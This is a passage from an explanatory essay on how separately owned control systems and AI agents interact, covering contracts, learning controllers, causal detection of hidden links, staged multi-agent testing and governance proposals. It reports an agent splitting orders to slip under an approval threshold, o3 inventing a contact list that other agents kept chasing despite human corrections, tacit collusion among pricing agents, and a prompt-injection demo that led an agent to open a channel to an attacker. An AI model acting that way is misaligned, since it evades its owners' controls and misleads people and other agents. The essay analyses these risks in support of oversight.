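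The method was tested in six simulated environments. In one, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third runs through. The runner can enter only if it can rely on the others' promise to stay where they are. In three of the environments, no set of separate limits could meet the chosen safety requirement without such promises. To find suitable contracts, the program considered up to 12,001 combinations in the largest cases and certified up to 390 as safe.

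*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) adds time limits and required success rates to the contracts, so one agent can replace another that has different abilities without any change to the rest of the team. The resulting teams completed every final test on three simulated tasks, and comparable methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. The approach assumes that an idle agent does not affect the others' work, which is reasonable for pieces on a game board. However, an idle program on a shared computer may still hold memory or a lock that another program needs.

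Engineers have also applied contracts outside games. *Formal Control of New England 39-Bus Test System* (2023) divides a standard model of a power grid into three parts, and engineers can design the controller for each part separately. For AI agents, *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each tool call while the agent runs. In its refund example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and the agent guarantees to stay within the authorised amount. Separating the assumption from the guarantee helps an investigator decide whether the policy service or the agent was at fault.

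The learning agents in these tests worked towards a shared goal under one designer. No published test appears to have used assume-guarantee contracts between systems with separate owners, who might disagree about the terms or conceal a violation.

### When a system learns

Relative gains describe the office heaters' effects on temperature, so they stay the same when a thermostat learns a new rule. But the array compares only two extremes, with the other loop off or perfectly controlled, and a learning thermostat can move between them. If the south thermostat responds to each degree of error with one unit of heat, the north heater's effect is 0.68. If the south thermostat learns to respond with four units, the effect falls to 0.49, even though the north thermostat hasn't changed.

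A small-gain guarantee still holds as a system learns, provided the system's gain stays within its allowed limit. The owner can enforce this limit with a filter that reduces any response exceeding the allowed multiple of the incoming signal. The filter works whatever the system has learned, but it also reduces strong responses that would have been useful.

A controller can be passive at both a low and a high gain, yet lose passivity while the gain is increasing. Compressing a spring of stiffness 1 by one unit takes 0.5 units of energy. If its stiffness rises to 3 while it is compressed, it returns 1.5 units, more than it received. The spring is passive at either stiffness but not during the change, so an engineer who tested each version of a learning controller separately would miss the problem.

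Contracts remain valid as long as the learned behaviour stays within the guarantees. The method of Adalat and colleagues blocks every action outside the certified limits and lets agents continue learning within them. Agents can also switch to a different certified contract, but only between episodes, when the environment resets. A live market or power grid does not reset in this way. The proof also requires a model of the environment that includes everything relevant to safety, so it does not cover links the modellers left out.

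### Looking for links in running systems

Unmodelled links between systems may still be detectable in their behaviour. The most reliable way to find them is to make a small, deliberate change and observe the response. Engineers test an inverter's impedance this way, and the same approach works for software.

Suppose a team suspects that its booking site slows another team's payroll program. It could run a few extra copies of the site during randomly chosen minutes and compare how long payroll jobs take with and without them. Because the timing is random, other influences, such as the end of the month, are unlikely to follow the same schedule. The team only needs to control its own program and see the other's results.

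A small effect can take a long time to detect. If the extra copies add 0.5 seconds to a job, and job times normally vary with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the team needs about 1,800 minutes with the extra copies and 1,800 without them, or 60 hours in total, for the effect to be three times its standard error. Doubling the effect to one second would cut the test to 15 hours, but a larger disturbance is more likely to do harm.

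Small changes also do not reveal links that appear only beyond a threshold. The data centres in Virginia disconnected after the third brief voltage dip, so a single dip would not have shown this behaviour.

If nobody is willing to disturb the systems, analysts can look for patterns in existing records. Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, tests whether the past of one series helps to predict another. In its simplest form, an analyst fits two equations:

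yₜ = a·yₜ₋₁ + error

yₜ = a·yₜ₋₁ + b·xₜ₋₁ + error.

If the second equation predicts y clearly better, x "Granger-causes" y. The name is misleading, because the test measures prediction and not cause.

This version finds only linear relations. Transfer entropy asks how much the past of x reduces uncertainty about y, whatever the form of the relation:

T = H(yₜ | past of y) − H(yₜ | past of y and past of x),

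where H is uncertainty measured in bits. Suppose x is a series of coin flips, and y is 1 whenever the last two flips differed. Neither flip predicts y by itself, so the linear test finds nothing. The two flips together determine y completely, so the transfer entropy is one bit. The price is a need for more data. If x and y can each take ten values and the analyst looks two steps back, there are 100,000 possible combinations to estimate.

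Both methods can report a link that does not exist. Suppose customer demand changes at random from minute to minute. A shop's website matches its number of servers to demand one minute later, and its warehouse program responds to demand two minutes later. Neither program affects the other.

| Minute | Demand | Website servers | Warehouse servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | – | – |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | – |
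| 3 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 9 | 6 |

The warehouse program's server count matches the website's count from a minute earlier because both respond to demand. An analyst who cannot see demand would find that the website's count perfectly predicts the warehouse's, and both methods would report a link. The link disappears if the analyst includes demand, but the analyst must first know that demand matters. Deliberately adding servers to the website settles the question without that knowledge, because the warehouse program's count does not change.

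The methods can also miss a real link. For example, Hansen's two pricing programs could come to set identical prices. One seller's past prices then added nothing to a prediction based on the other's, even though each program's price affected what the other learned.

*Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) applies causal analysis to programs that control mobile networks. The method trains a model to predict the network's performance from its settings and finds which settings influence the prediction. It then draws a graph of causes and effects and estimates how much each conflicting setting changes performance. The method does not require the vendors' code, but a graph that omits a common cause, such as a burst of traffic, could still show a false link. There appears to be no published test of such a detector on an operator's live network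 with programs from several vendors.

### Testing groups of AI agents in stages

An AI agent may behave differently after several rounds of messages, so its responses to single prompts reveal little about how a group will behave. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, recommend four stages of testing, each with more exposure to real consequences:

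1. **Simulation:** simple scenarios give early clues about how the agents coordinate.
2. **Sandbox:** the agents work under realistic conditions but in complete isolation.
3. **Pilot:** they do real work on a small scale, with extra safeguards and human oversight.
4. **Full deployment:** monitoring covers known failures, and people have ways to report new ones.

If a result contradicts those from an earlier stage, the testers should investigate before continuing. A successful pilot can also mislead them, because the extra human oversight may hide coordination problems that appear once that oversight is reduced.

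In simulations, testers can vary the number of agents, cut off communication or add an agent that malfunctions. Reid and colleagues also suggest rewording the agents' instructions without changing the meaning, because small differences can alter how a group behaves. Changing the wording or giving an agent a new tool in effect creates a different agent, so earlier results may no longer apply.

Testers should measure more than each agent's own success. In one of the report's invented examples, a purchasing agent tries to keep goods in stock, while another agent protects the company's cash by requiring approval for large orders. The purchasing agent responds by splitting its purchases into orders of $9,999, just below the approval threshold. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts. A tester would see the problem only by also tracking the company's overall profit.

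Simulations need many repetitions because agents do not behave the same way each time. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that it will not occur in 100 runs, and a 5% chance that it will not occur in 300.

Reid and colleagues propose a safety factor to allow for differences between simulation and reality. If the agents fail in 2% of simulated runs and the factor is 5, the organisation should plan for a failure rate of 10%. The factor depends on how far the testers trust the simulation, which is a matter of judgement. The method also does not work when a simulation shows no failures, since any multiple of zero is zero. This could happen because the simulation omits a link between agents. Reid and colleagues therefore warn against treating an absence of failures as proof of safety, and recommend deliberately trying to make the group fail.

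This guidance covers agents owned by one organisation, which can configure them all and run them in the same simulation. When agents have different owners, a tester would need copies of the other companies' agents, configured as those companies use them. Shared protocols such as MCP and A2A do not remove this difficulty. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* points out that they let agents communicate but do not make their interactions reliable.

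### Limits that work without knowing the other system

An owner who cannot test all the systems together can still limit their own system. These limits require little knowledge of the other systems, but each has a drawback.

**Separation of timescales** makes one controller much slower than another, so that the fast one settles before the slow one acts. In the calculation based on Ford's example, two controllers with gains of 1.2 made the imbalance grow by 40% a minute. If the power optimiser acted only once every ten minutes, the load balancer would act alone for nine minutes in each cycle, and the imbalance would shrink to less than a millionth of its original size. However, the optimiser would also respond more slowly to real changes in demand, so it would save less electricity.

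The owners also have to agree on which controller will be slow. If both controllers switch to ten-minute cycles, they can still act on the same reading, and the imbalance grows by 40% every ten minutes instead. *Interaction* shows that when engineers have already decoupled loops for slow changes, slowing the loops enough can make the remaining interaction as small as desired. The chapter advises considering other designs if this reduces performance too much.

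**Random delays** make systems less likely to act at the same moment. If the two copies of Call ASAP in the telephone example each waited for one of ten time slots chosen at random, they would have a one in ten chance of colliding again and a one in a thousand chance of colliding three times in a row. The delays make the average wait longer. They do not help if there is too much work in total, as in a retry storm, or if no stable arrangement exists, as in BAD GADGET.

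**Rate limits** restrict how far or how often a system may act. If each of Ford's controllers could correct at most 5 percentage points a minute, an imbalance of 5% would keep swinging between 5% and −5% instead of growing. The limit would also slow the response to real trouble, since one controller working alone would need ten minutes to correct an imbalance of 50 points. Route flap damping and trading halts are similar but stricter limits, and both can block useful activity.

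**Dead bands** are ranges in which a controller does nothing. If both of Ford's controllers did not respond to imbalances below 2%, an imbalance of 1% would stay at 1% instead of starting an oscillation. The drawback is that small errors remain uncorrected. A dead band also doesn't help with disturbances large enough to leave it, so an imbalance of 5% would grow just as before.

**Locks** on shared resources prevent two programs from overwriting each other's work halfway through. While one program holds a lock, the others have to wait, and if it crashes, they can be blocked indefinitely. Engineers can make locks expire, but a slow program may then resume work after its lock has passed to another. Two programs can also deadlock if each holds a lock that the other needs. A shared rule that programs always take locks in the same order prevents this. Even a perfect lock does not resolve conflicting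 goals. Anthropic's three agents could have taken turns locking the server, and each could still have replaced the previous agent's program.

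## Proposals for overseeing interactions that no single owner controls

An owner can limit its own system, but it cannot read other owners' logs, stop their systems in an emergency or make them set similar limits. The controls it can use therefore depend on the rules it shares with them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report written for the Australian government, sorts groups of AI agents into three tiers on this basis.

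| Tier | Who sets the rules | Failures that become important | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation that governs every agent | Misunderstandings, spreading errors, leaked data | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations under an agreement, or a platform they all use | Collusion, overuse of shared resources, simultaneous reactions | Each organisation for its own agents, and whoever runs the shared framework |
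| Open environment | Nobody for the whole | Fake identities, compromised public tools, agents that copy themselves | Each organisation for its own agents, and voluntary groups that build shared infrastructure |

A company chooses its tier by deciding which other agents its own agents may interact with, but it can also change tier without noticing. For example, a customer service agent built to talk to people becomes part of a larger system when a customer uses an AI agent to contact it.

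### A purchasing agent in each tier

Several of the report's invented examples involve purchases. In the single-owner case, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request in plain text to a booking agent, which assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Because the company owns both agents, it can replace the plain text with a form. The booking agent then finds that the departure airport and cabin class are missing and asks for them.

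Agents can also mislead one another without exchanging a message. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days searching for the list, although people kept telling them it did not exist. An owner could reduce this risk by labelling each file with its creator and the evidence behind it.

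In the federated case, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. While the agent negotiates with a seller's agent over several days, the company realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. Its agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to pay more than $10,000. AWS's slow enactor also relied on an outdated check in October 2025. Here, though, the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process, because the seller may already have shipped the goods and the company cannot simply undo the purchase.

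The buyer can make its agent check the limit again before committing. Only the marketplace can require both agents to confirm the terms or add a cooling-off period to every deal.

In the open case, a purchasing agent finds a product comparison service in a public directory of tools. The service favours some sellers or secretly collects the data it receives. Nobody has the authority to remove it, and the buyer has no dispute process. The buyer can restrict its agent's tools, treat their answers as untrusted and cap its spending. Further protection depends on voluntary cooperation, such as publishers adding cryptographic signatures, which would show where a tool came from but not whether its comparisons were fair.

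### Delays can make a market less stable

Agents in a shared marketplace can disturb it just by reacting to the same prices. Suppose one insurer cuts its price slightly and thousands of customers' agents switch to it at once. If it then raises its price, the agents all move to the next cheapest insurer, which then raises its price too. Reid and colleagues suggest requiring a delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, to slow and dampen this cycle.

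A delay gives people time to step in, but it can also enlarge the swings, because agents then act on old prices. The arithmetic from Ford's two-server example shows how. A single controller with a gain of 1.2 shrinks an imbalance to a fifth of its size each minute. If every correction takes effect a minute late, the imbalance instead follows

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 1.2xₜ₋₁.

A sudden imbalance of 5% grows as it swings to −7%, 9.6% and then −12.8%. A marketplace could reduce the danger of such growing swings by making agents recheck the current price just before each deal clears.

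### Why separate records do not show the whole

Suppose a buyer and a seller dispute an order that their agents agreed on. The two companies' logs may identify the same agent differently, and neither company can be sure that the other has not altered its records. Reid and colleagues propose shared identities, logs that reveal tampering, and a signature from each company on its own records. A signature shows that the company stands by its record, but it does not prove that the recorded action happened.

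Shared identification already exists for some payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks on both sides of a payment recognise that an agent made it.

Monitoring each company's agent separately can also miss problems that the agents cause together. Suppose 100 companies each run an agent that sends 50 requests a minute to a service that can handle 4,000. Each company's monitor shows a modest, steady rate, but together the agents send 5,000. Only someone with access to all the figures, or to the service itself, can see the overload.

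Even a complete record does not include actions that systems have yet to take, such as the sell orders still to come during the flash crash of May 2010.

### Reach that grows after approval

Approval usually covers the tools and connections that an agent has when it starts work, but the agent may later follow a link from another party, connect to a new service or start other agents. The security company Zenity Labs demonstrated the danger with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. Malicious instructions led an agent to set up a new chat connection and answer messages from an attacker's bot through it.

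An owner who limits a general-purpose agent to a list of permitted services makes it less useful, because part of its value is that it can find new tools. Conventional risk assessment requires a full list of a system's activities in advance, which nobody can write for such an agent. Reid and colleagues suggest approving the agent's individual plans instead, or judging the agent on its record over time, as an employer judges an apprentice. Neither method would show how one owner's approved plan might interact with another's.

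### Eight infrastructure failures

Divided control was a problem for energy, transport, water and communications companies before it was a problem with AI agents. Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg (2020) studied it at the University of Bristol for the UK's National Infrastructure Commission. Their paper, *Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems*, uses eight failures that involved more than one sector.

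| Failure | An interaction that the researchers describe |
|---|---|
| Howard Street Tunnel fire, Baltimore, 2001 | A freight train fire broke a water main and melted internet cables |
| Northeast blackout, North America, 2003 | Power cuts disrupted water, transport and fuel supplies |
| Buncefield explosion, England, 2005 | Fuel shortages at Heathrow airport led to panic buying at petrol stations |
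| Gloucestershire floods, England, 2007 | Earlier flood defences may have made later flooding worse |
| Superstorm Sandy, New York, 2012 | Power cuts reduced fuel supplies, which delayed the repair of the power system |
| Storm Desmond, England, 2015 | A flooded substation cut off power, phones and card payments |
| Low-frequency event, Britain, August 2019 | A disturbance on the grid made trains shut down |
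| Victoria and London Bridge disruption, December 2019 | A power surge shut down rail signals without starting their backup supplies |

Most of these were mainly cascades. Superstorm Sandy is the clearest example of a feedback loop, since engineers needed fuel to restore power, and refineries needed power to supply that fuel. Some gas-fired power stations had also switched to liquid fuel as a precaution, which made the shortage worse.

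The failure of August 2019 shows how hard it can be to separate emergent coupling from a bug. After a lightning strike and the loss of generation at two sites, Britain's grid frequency fell to 48.8 hertz. Protection systems shut down 29 trains within a fifth of a second. The grid recovered within 14 minutes, but many trains had new software that only a technician could reset, so disruption lasted into the next day. The rail regulator reported that the software had worked as designed. The train operator reported that the manufacturer, Siemens, had meant drivers to be able to reset it. If so, part of the failure was an ordinary bug. There was also no sign that the stopped trains disturbed the grid in return.

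### Methods for finding emergent failures

Carhart and colleagues argue that investigators too often look for one root cause and trace a chain of events from it. This approach can miss failures in which every part works. They assessed three alternatives, drawing on earlier reviews.

| Method | What an analyst maps | Weakness in practice |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | How decisions at every level, from government to equipment, contributed to an event | Different analysts may reach different conclusions |
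| Functional Resonance Accident Model (FRAM) | How normal variations in several activities could combine | Industry has used it little, so its reliability is unknown |
| System-Theoretic Accident Model and Process (STAMP) | Who controls what, within which limits and with what feedback | It needs a lot of background information and perhaps training |

An analyst using STAMP on the rail signals, for example, would ask what triggered their backup supplies. The backups would start only if the main supply failed, so they did not start when the signals disconnected themselves from a main supply that was still live. The analyst could find this gap without predicting the surge that exposed it.

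A study that applied STAMP to roads in Queensland found that the method focused more on feedback between levels of authority than on feedback within a level. Ford's load balancer and power optimiser had no authority over each other, so an analyst using STAMP might overlook their interaction.

All three methods also need information from every organisation involved. According to an engineering review after Storm Desmond, so many companies and contractors had come to run local services that nobody had an overall view. Ford had pointed to the same problem in cloud computing.

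The Bristol study concludes that methods based on whole systems could help engineers build infrastructure that withstands failures nobody has predicted, but it contains no list of recommendations. According to the National Infrastructure Commission's *Emergent behaviour within the economic infrastructure system-of-systems*, the study formed part of the evidence for the Commission's main report on resilience, *Anticipate, React, Recover*.

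### A smart grid scenario

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) present a hypothetical scenario, warning that a mistake in a smart grid run by many AI systems could cause a widespread blackout.

The researchers used a hypothetical smart grid to identify patterns such as herding among trading agents, collusion without an explicit agreement, and chaotic markets caused by interactions between different kinds of agent. The study of German petrol stations makes such collusion more plausible. But a scenario can show only that a chain of events is conceivable, not how likely it is.

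### Keeping methods secret

Companies that want to keep their control methods secret could disclose limited information to a trusted third party, such as a marketplace operator. Reid and colleagues propose that the operator collect monitoring data from every participant and look for patterns such as simultaneous price changes. The operator would also provide a closed environment for testing the companies' agents together.

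In a 2025 trial run by Swift, the network that carries messages between banks, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Those banks all wanted to stop fraud, whereas companies usually profit when their pricing agents collude. A marketplace would therefore have to make disclosure compulsory.

Cryptography can limit what companies have to reveal. An agent could prove that it has enough money for a purchase without disclosing its balance. Proving how a program will behave is harder, especially if the program learns.

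The overseer, too, may need to keep some of its rules secret. Reid and colleagues propose automatic limits on the use of shared resources, with hidden triggers so that agents cannot learn to exploit them. The limiter is then another controller whose rules the participants do not know, so they cannot check how their own safeguards will interact with it.

### Who is liable for an interaction

Even a complete log may not show who is to blame. In the example of the overloaded service, removing any one company's requests would still leave 4,950 a minute, above the limit of 4,000. The companies caused the overload together, but it would have happened without any one of them.

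Reid and colleagues recommend deciding who is accountable before anything goes wrong, rather than relying on a search for one decisive mistake afterwards. An agreement between companies can also divide liability and name an arbitrator, which helps when each company insists its agent behaved correctly. In the overload example, the companies could agree to share the cost in proportion to their requests.

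Such an agreement binds only the companies that sign it. Shoppers who pay too much because of algorithmic collusion are not parties to it, and agents that meet on the open internet may have no agreement at all. The report leaves legal scholars and regulators to work out how existing law applies and whether new law is needed.

### When the overseer fails

A central overseer, such as a service that issues digital credentials to agents, creates a new dependency that all participants share. In current decentralised systems, credentials expire quickly because nobody can reliably tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. If a widely used issuer failed, many agents could lose their credentials within one renewal period, much as AWS's server manager lost its leases while DynamoDB was down. When the issuer recovered, the agents might all request new credentials at once and overload it.

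Agents can also corrupt the information that an overseer relies on. A service that rates agents by counting recommendations fails if one agent creates many identities that recommend each other. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human owners, an average of roughly 88 agents each. A count of agents can therefore greatly exaggerate the number of independent opinions, although these figures do not prove manipulation.

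For open environments, Reid and colleagues propose polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate in the same area. This reduces reliance on any one authority but makes quick action harder. If a fault spread through several marketplaces and tool directories, their operators would have to coordinate to stop it. No standards body has brought them together to plan for this, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that ordered a halt.

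Separate halts can also interfere with one another, as American trading halts did on 24 August 2015.

### What regulators have adopted

Reid and colleagues name no regulator that requires their proposed controls for AI agents with different owners. They make no policy recommendations, and according to the report, its publication does not commit the Australian government to any course of action. They also found no widely trusted issuer of agent identities. Let's Encrypt, a free automated service, filled a similar gap for websites.

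Closer equivalents exist where one body already runs the shared system. Manufacturers give Australia's electricity market operator black-box models of their inverters, which is a working form of disclosure to a trusted third party. NERC has made a similar but voluntary request that North American grid companies collect data centres' protection settings.
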